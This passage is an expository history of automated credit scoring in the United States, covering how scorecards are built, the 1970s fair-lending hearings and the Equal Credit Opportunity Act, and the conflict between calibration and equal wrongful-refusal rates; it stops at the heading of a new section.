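# Early warnings about automated credit decisions and the harms that followed

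## How lenders automated credit decisions, and what counts as harm

Credit scoring uses a statistical formula to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. The formula turns facts about an applicant into a number, the credit score, which lenders use to decide whether to lend and at what price. American department stores and finance companies adopted the method in the late 1950s, most large banks and card issuers had adopted it by the end of the 1970s, and mortgage lenders followed in the 1990s. From the 1970s on, legislators, regulators, scholars and campaigners argued over how automated decisions would affect borrowers. Their predictions can now be checked against decades of lending, provided it is clear how the formulas work and what counts as harm.

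### Loan officers and scorecards

Before credit scoring, loan officers made decisions using experience and rules of thumb, a practice known as judgmental lending. The rules often set a series of requirements, such as a minimum loan size or a maximum ratio of debt to income. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), a lender might reject an applicant who failed one requirement without looking at the rest of the application. Officers also differed in their judgments because each had learned from different past loans. Ritter's *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?* (2012) recounts that in the early 1970s officers used credit reports, income, age, gender, references and "reputation". Several of these left plenty of room for prejudice.

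A scorecard replaces the hurdles with a total score. It is a table that gives points for each characteristic of an applicant, and a clerk or a computer adds them up. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of the scorecards sold by the California firm Fair Isaac, includes a sample scorecard for "The Example Bank". Four of its rows are shown below.

| Characteristic | Answers and points |
|---|---|
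| Years at address | under 3.5, or no answer: 30; 3.5 to 7.49: 38; 7.5 or more: 42 |
| Bank account | none: 10; savings only: 20; checking only: 28; both: 34 |
| Finance company | any: 0; none listed: 22 |
| Worst credit-bureau rating | none: 16; no rating: 5; one derogatory: −13; two or more: −40 |

Suppose a lender uses only these four rows and sets its cut-off, the score below which it refuses applicants, at 70. One applicant has lived at the same address for five years (38), has a checking account (28), lists a finance company (0) and has one derogatory report (−13). The total is 53, so the lender refuses the loan. A second applicant also has one derogatory report (−13) but has lived at the same address for eight years (42), has both kinds of account (34) and lists no finance company (22). The total is 85, so the lender approves the loan. A loan officer who first required a clean credit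 report would have refused both applicants.

A lender can deduct 22 points from an applicant's score for dealing with a finance company without explaining why that matters. Thomas's *Consumer Credit Modelling* describes this philosophy as pragmatic: modelers considered any information that improved the prediction and did not try to explain why people default. Staff can still override the score by deciding against its recommendation. Bank examiners pay attention to these overrides because they can let an officer's bias back in.

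### Fitting the points to past loans

The points come from old loans. Analysts draw a sample of past accounts and sort them into "goods", which the borrowers repaid as agreed, and "bads", on which they defaulted. The definition of a bad is a choice; missing three payments in a row within twelve months is a typical one. A traditional rule of thumb, the Federal Reserve Board reports, asks for at least 1,500 bads. For each account the analysts take what the lender could have known at the time of application, and they look for the answers that best separated goods from bads. The usual tool is logistic regression, which finds the weights *w* that best fit the equation

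ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

Here *p* is the probability that the account turns out good, and each *x* records one of the applicant's answers. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of repayment. The weights, rescaled to whole numbers, become the points on the card. A lender that wants odds of at least 20 to 1 sets its cut-off at the score where *p* is 20/21, or about 95%.

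Fitting all the weights at once accounts for overlap between characteristics, which a loan officer may miss. *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (Fishelson-Holstine, 2004) gives the example of young borrowers, who are also less likely to have held a job for long or to own a home. An officer who marks an applicant down for all three may be counting much the same fact three times, while the regression divides the penalty among them. Because of this overlap, most candidate characteristics add little once the best ones are in, and a typical model keeps eight to fifteen out of hundreds. The analysts then test the model on accounts they held back from the fitting and drop whatever fails to predict there.

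This procedure has a gap that statistical care cannot close, because a lender has repayment records only for people it has lent to. If its officers turned away nearly everyone in a certain group for years, its files contain almost no evidence on whether those people would have repaid, and a scorecard built from the files is unlikely to reveal the officers' mistake. Modelers use techniques called reject inference to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, but they still dispute whether the estimates are any good. Thomas points to a direct remedy, which is to accept a random sample of the applicants the system would refuse and see whether they repay, though the lender loses money on the extra defaults. Poon concludes more broadly that the original scorecard was office equipment for reproducing a lender's earlier pattern of outcomes, and that it is a mistake to read its output as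 a measurement of the individual.

### From store counters to mortgages

In the 1940s, a few retailers and lenders tried point systems in which experts set the points by judgment. William Fair and Earl Isaac, who founded their firm in 1956 after working at the Stanford Research Institute, used a computer to determine the points instead. They wrote to fifty of the country's top consumer lenders and got one reply, from a subsidiary of the American Investment Company in St. Louis. The subsidiary was using scorecards by 1958. By 1969, Poon writes, seven regional versions covered the company's 800 offices. Clerks added up the points by hand, often in front of the customer, which is one reason the cards had only ten or twelve questions.

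Other lenders held back from credit scoring until the early 1970s. By the end of that decade, 60% of the largest banks and 70% of finance companies used it for at least one kind of credit. Those figures come from Fishelson-Holstine, a Fair Isaac vice president, who also makes the sales argument that a lender moving from judgment to scoring could cut its losses by 20–30% while accepting the same share of applicants, or accept 20–30% more applicants at the same level of loss. Fair Isaac had a commercial interest in these numbers, though the spread of scoring suggests that lenders saw some merit in them.

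These were all custom scorecards, each fitted to one lender's own customers, and they were little help in judging applicants the lender had no history with. Credit bureaus, which pool payment records from many lenders, removed that limit as they grew from local offices into national databases. In 1987 Management Decision Systems released the first mass-marketed score computed from bureau files alone, designed mainly to predict bankruptcy. Fair Isaac's general-purpose FICO score followed in 1989. Its most common version runs from 300 to 850, and any lender can buy it for almost anyone with a credit history. According to Fair Isaac data reported by the Federal Reserve Board, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, compared with less than 1% among those scoring 760 or above.

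Credit scoring came to mortgages last. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, recommended bureau scores for the loans they bought. Their recommendation had wide influence because they bought loans from lenders all over the country. By 2004 Fair Isaac estimated that its scores were used in more than three-quarters of American mortgages. Also in 1995, Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector, an early automated underwriting system. Such software weighs a whole mortgage application, including credit, income and property, and recommends a decision. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview*, Freddie Mac presents it as a way to bring the efficiency of the mainstream market to people outside it.

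### What Congress prohibited

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, when credit scoring was spreading but loan officers still made many decisions. The Act barred creditors from discriminating on the basis of sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction. In 1976, after hearings at which scoring was disputed, Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age. It also extended protection to people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have in good faith used their rights under the consumer credit laws. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

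Under a special rule for age, lenders may use it as a predictor only in a system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Braunstein (2010), testifying to Congress as head of the Federal Reserve's consumer division, sets out the requirements in *Credit scoring*. The developers must work from data on real creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, serve a legitimate business purpose, use accepted statistical methods, and retest the system periodically. The law treats any other system as judgmental lending, even if it relies on calculation.

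Disparate treatment, one of three terms that recur in arguments about these rules, means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. Before the Act, lenders did this when they discounted a working woman's wages, often by half or more, even if she was the main earner.

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. Ritter gives the example of a lender that makes no mortgages below $50,000. The rule applies to everyone, yet it may shut out more minority applicants, whose incomes and home values are lower on average. Under Regulation B as it stood for decades, such a lender had to show a legitimate business need for the rule. It could still lose if a challenger identified a less discriminatory way to meet the same need.

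A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one. Length of credit history is a mild example. Young people cannot have long histories, and when Federal Reserve staff rebuilt a scoring model to remove the influence of age, they found that this variable had partly been a proxy for age. It also predicted default independently of age, so a lender could not drop it without losing accuracy.

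The legal basis for disparate-impact claims in lending has recently changed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention effects. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could consider them, and the Federal Reserve relied on that legislative history when it added an "effects test" to Regulation B in 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the regulation in 2011, removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule holding that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The change took effect on July 21, 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing these claims.

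Civil rights and community groups are contesting the CFPB's rule in court. Rouzer (2026) announced a suit on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, and Law360 counted it as the second in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this Act allows disparate-impact claims, though in 2015 it allowed them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Researchers can still measure disparate impact despite the rule and the unsettled law.

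### Five kinds of harm

Discrimination concerns who bears a harm, but there are also different kinds of harm. The most familiar is wrongful refusal, in which a lender turns down someone who would have repaid. This happens far more often than the word "wrongful" suggests. If the cut-off is set at odds of 20 to 1 that an applicant will repay, roughly 95 in 100 of the people who score just below it would have repaid. Refusing them is still sound policy for the lender, which never learns which five would have defaulted.

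Many lenders now use credit scores to set interest rates as well as to approve or reject applications. They charge more as scores fall, a practice called risk-based pricing, so an error or bias can lead to a higher rate on an approved loan. A borrower may also pay too much because a lender steered them into a worse product than their record warrants, which does not show up in approval statistics.

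Exclusion for lack of records is a separate problem from scoring errors, because the people affected have no score at all. Some have no file at any credit bureau, and others have a thin file, which contains too little information for a reliable score. Industry estimates in 2007 put the two groups together at 35 to 50 million Americans.

Lenders also make decisions that nobody explains. Applicants could see which questions counted on early scorecards, but Fair Isaac's customers were advised not to disclose the points, for fear that people would change their answers. Regulation B requires lenders to notify applicants when they refuse credit, but applicants may not learn much from the notice.

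The last harm occurs when a lender approves a loan that ruins the borrower. A credit score ranks the risk to the lender, so someone who keeps up the payments by falling behind on the rent is recorded as a good account. Experian's *Risk in an open data world* (2020) includes a passage from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority saying that firms have strong commercial reasons to predict default, but weaker ones to ask whether credit will damage the finances of a customer who stays profitable. Thomas notes that Australia obliges lenders to check income against outgoings before they lend. A lender that lowers its cut-off will wrongly refuse fewer people but will probably also make more such harmful loans, so evidence of wider access does not by itself show whether borrowers gained.

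### Compared with what?

At a hypothetical bank, loan officers approve 70% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. After a scorecard replaces them, the rates are 75% and 55%. The scorecard is an improvement over the loan officers, because both groups' approval rates rise and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. But compared with equal outcomes, it leaves a large disparity and makes that disparity seem more legitimate because a formula produced it.

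Braunstein told Congress that scoring had made lending more consistent and had reduced the discretion that can allow discrimination. Braunstein also reported that Black and Hispanic people, and people under 30, had lower average scores than others. These findings can both be true, because the first is about how lenders make decisions and the second is about how scores differ between groups.

Neither standard is clearly the right one. Doing better than the loan officers of 1970 is a low standard if they were as prejudiced as the record of women's discounted wages suggests. But an accurate formula will not produce equal outcomes as long as the groups' finances differ, and Ritter stresses that discrimination in jobs, schooling and housing can make them differ before anyone applies for a loan. A lender with no prejudice would then still refuse one group more often. Lending data alone cannot settle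 whether to call that a harm of scoring or a harm done elsewhere that scoring passes on, because that is a question about responsibility.

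## What critics and defenders predicted in the 1970s

Most complaints about credit discrimination that reached Congress in the early 1970s did not involve statistics. Witnesses described loan officers who distrusted working women, and lenders that refused a card to anyone over 65. Scoring entered the debate because some of the largest lenders already used it and wanted to keep variables that Congress was preparing to ban. Witnesses at the same hearings, and sometimes the same witness, raised fears about prejudiced officers, blanket rules and the formulas themselves. These fears need separate treatment because a scorecard could remove both loan officers' prejudice and blanket rules and still be unfair in a different way.

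### The 1972 Commission and its trust in competition

The National Commission on Consumer Finance, which Congress set up in 1968 to study the industry, made an early official case for credit scoring in *Consumer Credit in the United States* (1972). The Commission also gathered much of the evidence of discrimination that later led to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Reizenstein (1981), in *A Fresh Look At The Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, lists its five findings about women. Single women had more trouble getting credit than single men. Lenders made women reapply when they married, were unwilling to give a married woman an account in her own name, and usually left out the wife's income when a couple applied. Divorced, widowed and separated women had trouble getting credit again. These practices reflected an assumption that women would marry, have children and stop earning. Some lenders asked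 about birth control, and some demanded a sworn statement that the applicant would not endanger the loan by having children.

The Commission's economists expected the market to correct such behavior. They reasoned that lenders make money by telling good risks from bad, so one that turned away creditworthy women would lose income to a rival. The economist Gary Becker had similarly described discrimination in 1957 as a willingness to forfeit income to avoid certain people. The Commission therefore recommended increasing competition instead of a ban. It also urged lenders to develop scoring systems, which would show whether a given trait was related to repayment. It would not make scoring compulsory, because small lenders could not afford it.

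This forecast applied only to lenders who were wrong about a group. Competition does not punish a lender for using a group trait that does predict default, and the Commission thought that kind of discrimination as acceptable in lending as in insurance. Competition may also work slowly if most lenders make the same mistake. Reizenstein cites a 1964 study in which Paul Smith found that 176 of 8,795 accounts held by single men had ended in default (2%), against 33 of 4,337 held by single women (0.8%). The study covered only people whom lenders had already accepted, so it does not show how all single women would have repaid, but it is consistent with Reizenstein's charge that lenders held women to a higher standard. Eight years after Smith's study, the Commission still found that single women had more trouble getting credit than single men, although rival lenders should have wanted their business.

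Five of the Commission's six political appointees dissented from parts of the report. Representative Henry Gonzalez complained that many of the findings were the staff's rather than the Commission's. Others thought the staff had used econometrics to reach conclusions unfit for the real world.

### Prejudiced officers and blanket rules

In June 1974 the House Subcommittee on Consumer Affairs (1974) took up two bills. H.R. 14856 would have banned discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, age, sex or marital status, while H.R. 14908 covered only sex and marital status. Congress enacted the narrower protection that October and considered the other categories in 1975, with House hearings in April and Senate hearings in July. Poon's history of scorecards reproduces much of the testimony.

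Supporters of the bills predicted that, without a law, prejudiced officers would go on refusing people who would have repaid. Lenders often made a single, divorced or widowed woman find a male relative to co-sign her mortgage, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (2012). Bankers answered with the Commission's argument. Forrest Jones, speaking for the American Bankers Association in July 1975, said that most of the abuses in question were short-lived. The Interbank Card Association thought discrimination was unlikely in the first place because lenders were too interested in profit. John Dillon of National BankAmericard, which ran one of the two big bank cards, said yes when Senator Joseph Biden asked whether he meant that not discriminating was just good business.

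The case for older applicants was harder to dismiss because lenders had put their rules in writing. John Martin presented the lenders' letters in 1975 on behalf of the National Retired Teachers Association and the American Association of Retired Persons. In November 1973, MasterCharge had told an applicant in South Dakota that its insurance regulations ruled out cards for people over 65. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, told customers who reached 63 to stop writing checks on their credit accounts. The card issuers gave free life insurance with each account, and their insurers would not cover anyone older. Meanwhile, shops had begun to refuse personal checks from people without a major credit card, so retired people who had always paid cash found they needed one.

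One of Martin's cases was a Mr. Brown of Lakewood, New Jersey, whom MasterCharge had invited to apply and then rejected. He had a retirement income of over $14,000, about $50,000 in securities and an apartment he owned outright, and he owed $50 to Texaco. Brown did not need the card, but he objected to the suggestion that he was unreliable.

Martin asked that lenders judge a man in his seventies with no credit history by the same criteria as a man in his twenties with none. A scorecard with no question about age would have met that demand. Arthur Flemming, chairman of the US Commission on Civil Rights, went further at the April 1975 hearing. He wanted lenders to treat older people as individuals even where a statistical study showed that their risk was "a little bit greater". He was objecting at least to scoring by age, and perhaps to scoring itself.

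### "Statistics of loss experience"

Representative Leonor Sullivan, who chaired the House subcommittee, had raised the objection in general terms on October 2, 1974, when she said the new law would make a creditor look at the individual's creditworthiness and not at "statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". The Commission on Civil Rights, in recommendations printed with the April 1975 hearings, likewise wanted lenders to assess each application individually and use no actuarial or statistical findings.

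Nobody could have met this demand literally. A lender cannot be certain whether a stranger will repay, and has to reason from other people who resemble the applicant in some way. A loan officer who trusts a homeowner does the same without writing down the numbers. Sullivan's words are stronger as a warning about which resemblances should count, and the hearings produced an alarming example.

Sheldon Feldman of the Federal Trade Commission testified in 1975 that a major finance company had scored applicants by race. A white applicant might get seven points, an applicant of Spanish origin four and a Black applicant none. The assistant vice president of the company, Household Finance, replied by letter that the scheme had been a test, which an outside firm had developed and Household had dropped in 1970.

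The outside firm was Fair Isaac, whose own people remember the episode as a victory over prejudice. Robert Sanderson, who worked on the project, told Poon that a Household executive suspected Black customers repaid less reliably than white customers, other things being equal. Earl Isaac proposed checking this against the data. His team built one scorecard with race and one without, and the results were practically identical. Sanderson said race did predict repayment on its own, but added almost nothing once the scorecard included applicants' other answers.

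Poon points out that a weakness in this proof is that Isaac's data came from customers whom Household had already accepted. If its officers had accepted only the Black applicants who most resembled their best white customers, the files would show the two groups repaying alike, regardless of how other people repaid. Fair Isaac had also shown that it would put race on a scorecard if race improved the prediction, so critics who feared that formulas could carry racial distinctions into lending were describing something a company had tried.

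### Montgomery Ward's defense

Fair Isaac's customers testified at these hearings, but the firm itself did not. The best prepared customer was Montgomery Ward, a retailer that had been buying scorecards from the firm since the early 1960s and by 1975 had 26 of them for different parts of the country. Richard Cremer, its assistant corporate credit manager, appeared before the House in April and the Senate in July. At the July hearing, Biden told him that the senators most wanted to hear the part about the scoring system.

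Cremer first distinguished scoring from what the trade called blackballing, the old practice of rejecting everyone in a suspect category. Ward's system used about twelve characteristics, each included only if it helped distinguish good accounts from bad ones. Sex, for example, would be dropped if men held the same share of good accounts as of bad ones. No single characteristic could cause a rejection. Each applicant belonged to many groups at once, and Cremer calculated that the 26 scorecards together allowed for about half a trillion combinations of answers. He also claimed less for the system than later salesmen did, saying that it compared an applicant with people Ward had dealt with before and did not measure creditworthiness in the abstract.

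Other users confirmed that these comparisons might not hold for a different group of customers. A senior vice president of Republic Bank of Dallas told the House he was amazed to find that the scorecard built for the bank's credit card could not separate good customers from bad among those with another type of credit account.

Cremer's argument defeats the blanket rule, but it is weaker against the complaint that a group trait might change the decision even when it is only one factor in the score. Suppose that three applicants differ only in race, and each has 65 points from their other answers at a lender with a cut-off of 70. With Feldman's race points added, the white applicant reaches 72 and gets the loan. The lender refuses the applicant of Spanish origin, who has 69, and the Black applicant, who still has 65.

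Interbank asked Congress to forbid only discrimination based "solely" on race, color, religion or national origin, and the American Bankers Association proposed similar wording for age. A scorecard never relies on a single factor, so a law with that wording would not have restricted scoring. Jeffrey Bucher of the Federal Reserve Board read the existing Act more strictly, and in April 1975 he told the House that a system giving extra points to married people was probably illegal.

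Among the defenders, Ward asked for freedom to use age, marital status or any other characteristic that its experience had shown to matter, arguing that fairness meant an accurate, checkable calculation of risk. By that definition, removing valid information would make decisions less fair as well as less accurate. Trade groups worried more about cost. The International Consumer Credit Association forecast that regulation would drive small creditors out of the business "in droves", and lawyers for the finance company Beneficial expected independent lenders to sell out to larger ones. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1977), critics of the first draft rules in 1975 warned that credit would become more expensive and standards stricter, so less credit would be available.

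### The compromise on age

Dillon had told the House that his company would accept a ban on discrimination by race, color, religion or national origin, but he asked for different treatment of age, which card issuers considered an important predictor. In 1976 Congress gave lenders part of what they wanted by allowing them to use age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as they did not give an elderly applicant's age a negative value.

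The Act didn't define "elderly" or "negative", so the Federal Reserve had to define them. *Proposed Revision of Regulation B* (1976), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York circular containing the draft that the Board published in July, gives the example of a lender that awarded its highest score for age to people between 55 and 60. That lender would have to give a 65-year-old at least as many points. The final rule defined "elderly" as 62 or older, because 62 was the earliest age at which Social Security paid retirement benefits.

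Suppose a lender's records support 10 points for applicants under 30, 18 for those aged 30 to 49, 26 for those aged 50 to 61 and 20 for anyone older. The lender must raise the oldest group to 26, whatever its records show, but may still give the youngest group 10. Congress had in effect accepted Flemming's principle for people 62 and older and the Commission's for everyone younger. That is hard to defend as a theory of fairness, though it answered the complaints Martin had brought.

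Lenders without a scoring system could consider age only if it affected something else, such as how long an applicant's income was likely to continue. The rules also dealt with the letters from MasterCharge by barring creditors from refusing or closing an account because their insurer would not cover someone of the customer's age.

Supporters expected a good deal from the new law. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), a White House file prepared for President Ford before he signed the bill, contains the agencies' advice. The Office of Consumer Affairs predicted that the law would expose stereotyped generalizations and stop blackballing. It also thought that having to explain refusals would push lenders toward relevant criteria. John Buggs, staff director of the Commission on Civil Rights, predicted that the law would effectively eliminate credit discrimination "in its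 most arbitrary forms". That phrase describes a blanket rule or a loan officer's whim much better than a statistical disparity.

### How the effects test came in

Banning the use of listed traits did not settle how to treat neutral-looking questions that had the same effect. Courts had faced this problem in employment cases such as *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where they considered the effect of a hiring practice as well as the employer's motive. The committee reports on the 1976 amendments cited these cases.

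Under the Board's July 1976 proposal, the applicant first had to show that the lender's use of some piece of information had the effect of denying credit to a substantial portion of a protected group. If the applicant did, the lender had to establish that the information had a "manifest relationship to creditworthiness". When the revised Regulation B took effect in March 1977, the effects test appeared in a footnote. Rohner (1979), in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, called that footnote probably the most ominous language in the regulation.

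The effects test was less of a threat to lenders with scorecards than it looked. Analysts kept a characteristic on a scorecard because it predicted default, so these lenders already had proof of a "manifest relationship" between the characteristic and creditworthiness. The applicant could then win only by finding a less discriminatory alternative, which could mean building a rival scorecard from data that the lender owned.

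Applicants also had trouble showing that the effect existed, because Regulation B barred lenders from asking about race in ordinary applications. For home purchase loans, however, lenders had to request race, sex, age and marital status so that regulators could monitor the lenders. But mortgage lenders did not use scoring in 1977, and the card issuers and retailers that did had no such records.

The first lawsuits went badly for applicants. In *Carroll v. Exxon*, an unmarried woman argued that counting dependents in a scoring system worked against single people, but the court found that she had not shown this effect. Another plaintiff claimed that a card issuer's use of length of employment was biased against women, then dropped the suit when an analysis of the applications showed no statistically significant difference. Rohner concluded that rejected applicants would not easily meet the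 test. These suits failed for lack of proof, which did not establish that the systems were fair.

### The sharper attack on scoring

Once the law was in place, the argument moved from prejudice to the formulas. Hsia (1978), in *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, compared scoring with the less precise and more subjective judgment of loan officers and asked how the new law applied to it. David Hsia was a staff attorney at the Federal Reserve and had visited Fair Isaac in June 1977 to learn how scorecards worked. He saw that lenders could defend themselves under the effects test more easily than employers could, since a default is much easier to measure than poor job performance. He suggested also using statistics to check the practices of lenders who did not use scoring. But he thought almost everything was unsettled about whether a particular scoring system discriminated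 illegally, because the law was undeveloped, few people understood the systems and proof was hard to get.

In April 1979 the Federal Reserve Board tried to settle part of the dispute by asking for comments on three practices, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1980). The first was giving points for the number of an applicant's jobs or sources of income. The second was giving no points for the amount of income from part-time work, a pension or alimony. A scorecard could therefore leave out income that many women and retired people lived on, even if it included no questions about sex or age. The Board also asked how lenders with scorecards should choose the reasons they gave for refusing credit. So many people wanted more time that the Board moved the deadline from June to August, and its staff issued a discussion paper in July.

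The Board's Consumer Advisory Council, whose members came from consumer groups, lenders and universities, voted 13 to 3 against a general ban on scoring the number of jobs or income sources. It preferred to let the enforcement agencies look for unlawful effects case by case. It reached no consensus on income from part-time work, pensions and alimony. It voted 11 to 0 to let lenders with scorecards explain a refusal either by the arithmetic of the score or by "judgmental reasons". That may have made the notices easier to read, but it also let lenders give rejected applicants reasons that were not the basis for the decision. The Office of Consumer Affairs had expected explanations to discipline lenders, which was unlikely if the explanations did not have to match the decisions.

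Fair Isaac had designed a code for telling people that where they lived had counted against them. People took offense, which led to a Senate bill against "credit card redlining", the use of location in screening applicants. The lawsuit *Cherry v. Amoco* also concerned this practice. William Fair attended the hearing on the bill. Poon dates the hearing to 1978, but it took place under the 96th Congress, which first met in January 1979.

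Fair estimated that lenders used scoring systems in 20 to 30% of the tens of millions of credit decisions made each year. He said little about location and attacked the whole policy of banning lenders from using certain information. He predicted that as lenders removed variables from their scorecards, they would accept more bad accounts per hundred borrowers, and that the results might be "directly contrary to the intention" of the law. Senator Carl Levin asked whether that meant lenders should be free to consider race. Fair said it did, if the object was to grant credit to the creditworthy, and gave the same answer for religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin.

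A made-up example shows what is right in this argument. Two groups of 100 applicants give identical answers to every permitted question, but 4 people in one group would default and 12 in the other. A lender that accepts risks of up to 10% and knows who is in which group lends to the safer 100 and has 4 defaults. If the law prevents the lender from knowing the group, all 200 applicants appear to have an 8% risk of default. The lender accepts everyone and has 16 defaults, twice the rate, as Fair's forecast about losses would suggest. But 88 more people who will repay now get loans, so it is not obvious that the decisions have become less fair. If the lender's limit is 6%, it refuses all 200 once it can't tell the groups apart, including 96 people in the safer group who would have repaid and whom it would otherwise have accepted. The effect on access therefore depends on the lender's limit and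 on how far other variables make up for the missing one.

As an alternative, Fair told the senators that if Congress wanted to favor Black applicants or women, it should say so openly and set a figure, such as an acceptance rate one percentage point higher. Lenders would then know what was required and comply, and everyone could measure the result. The proposal was more candid than most of what either side said in these years, but nothing came of it. Poon thinks it was either politically impossible or not understood.

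Noel Capon, a marketing scholar at Columbia University, argued the opposite in 1982. He objected to the modelers' pragmatic use of characteristics that nobody could explain. He wanted lenders to rely more on people's records of paying their debts and to be able to justify each question they scored. A study that the 1972 Commission had paid for illustrates his concern. Ronda Paul, a researcher at Purdue University, could not use the usual application form to build a scoring system that worked for low-income consumers. She suggested looking for signs of psychological traits such as planning for the future, possibly by asking about applicants' clubs, church and magazines.

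Fair and Capon disagreed about what a lender owes an applicant. Fair thought that proof a variable predicts default was enough to show it was not a stereotype. Capon thought that a person refused a loan deserved a reason connected with debt. Better data could not have settled this, because a variable may be highly predictive and still seem indecent to hold against someone. Capon's complaint was also easier to meet than Sullivan's, because a lender could remove the magazines from its scorecard and keep using it.

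### Did the law help scoring to spread?

Poon argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act ended up promoting credit scoring, even though the makers of scoring systems had resisted the Act. Fair Isaac and its customers had unsuccessfully asked Congress to leave their variables alone. But lenders now had to show that they treated applicants consistently, and scorecards were designed to do that. Many lenders had been put off by the price of a scorecard, which now became a cost of obeying the law. Poon observes that even the Commission on Civil Rights had unintentionally helped scoring spread, because it had objected to statistics but also asked lenders to apply objective criteria consistently.

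There is good evidence that lenders thought scored decisions were easier to defend. In 1976 *Banking*, the magazine of the American Bankers Association, told any bank making consumer loans in volume to start using point scoring "fast, and well". Roland Brandel, the lawyer who wrote the accompanying article, warned that subjective evaluation invited costly lawsuits, though he said the same of badly designed scorecards. The age rule also favored scoring, since only a sound scoring system could use age as a predictor in its own right. Sanderson told Poon that the Act had really benefited Fair Isaac by forcing reluctant lenders to adopt scoring. *The Regulation B Commentary Is Proposed*, a BankersOnline trade article on a later revision of the rules, reports that many lenders still thought scored decisions easier to defend. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises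 national banks, gave them more reason to think so. It advised that when a lender decides by score alone, applicants with different scores are not similarly situated, and different results for them are not disparate treatment.

The law's contribution is less certain. Sanderson worked for the seller, and a magazine's advice shows what lenders were told but not what they bought. Fair Isaac's internal history puts the change in lenders' attitudes at about 1972, two years before the Act, and the largest users had signed up long before that. Credit cards were also spreading, bringing far more applications than officers could comfortably read. The law probably sped up a change that had already begun.

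It had a clearer effect on Fair Isaac's product and how the company described it. In the 1970s the company held that a score was fair if the data supported it, and that race and sex were as legitimate to use as any other factor. In a pamphlet issued around 2003, it told borrowers that credit decisions are fairer with FICO scores and that the scores ignore gender, race, religion, nationality and marital status.

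## Whether scores treat groups alike: studies of credit files

To check whether a credit score treats groups alike, researchers take many people's scores on one date, wait a year or more, and count how many in each group defaulted. Deciding which counts would show equal treatment is harder than collecting them, because two reasonable standards conflict when groups default at different rates.

### Bradford's example

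Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, illustrated the problem in an exchange with Freddie Mac and Fair Isaac that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published. In his example, 100,000 people apply for mortgages, 10,000 from minority groups and 90,000 white. The scoring system predicts 3,000 defaults, all among people who score below 620, so the lender refuses everyone below that score. All of the minority applicants and 20,000 of the white applicants score below 620. One in ten of those refused would have defaulted, and Bradford assumed that this proportion was the same in both groups.

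| | Minority applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Refused | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Refused but would have repaid, as a share of all who applied | 90% | 20% |

Bradford made the example extreme for clarity, but he thought that most of the people turned away by real cut-offs in prime lending, the standard-price market, would also have repaid.

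Score calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same default rate in every group. Bradford's lender passes this test, at least on either side of the cut-off, since 10% of the people below 620 would default in both groups and nobody above 620 would. The wrongful-refusal rate is the share refused among applicants who would have repaid. The gap between the groups is wider on this measure than in Bradford's percentages, which he calculated from all applicants. The lender refuses all 9,000 minority applicants who would have repaid, but only 18,000 of the 88,000 white applicants who would have repaid, or about 20%.

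These results can occur together because Bradford's assumptions give the two groups very different default rates, 10% for minority applicants and 2.2% for white applicants. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that the conflict is general. Suppose that a score gives each person a probability of default. In a given group, let *p* be the share of people who will default, *x* the average probability given to those who will repay, and *y* the average given to those who will default. If the score is calibrated, the probabilities must average out to the group's true default rate:

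*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*

Rearranging gives *p* = *x* / (1 + *x* − *y*), so each pair of values for *x* and *y* fits only one default rate. Two groups with different default rates must therefore differ in *x*, in *y* or in both. The only exception is a perfect score, which gives 0 to everyone who will repay and 1 to everyone who will default. In Bradford's example, *y* is 10% in both groups, but *x* is 10% for minority applicants and about 2% for white applicants. The theorem concerns averages, so wrongful-refusal rates could still match at a particular cut-off, but a lender has no reason to expect that.

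A lender could force the rates to match. To do so, Bradford's lender would have to approve about 7,950 minority applicants with scores below 620 while refusing 20,000 white applicants who pose the same risk, which would be disparate treatment. It would be better to find information that separates the 9,000 minority applicants who would repay from the 1,000 who would not, which would move the score closer to the theorem's exception.

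Fair Isaac defended its scores as well calibrated, while Bradford criticized them for leading to wrongful refusals, so evidence for one side did not refute the other. Outside mortgage lending, hardly anyone could test calibration by race, because credit files do not record race.

### Matching credit files to people

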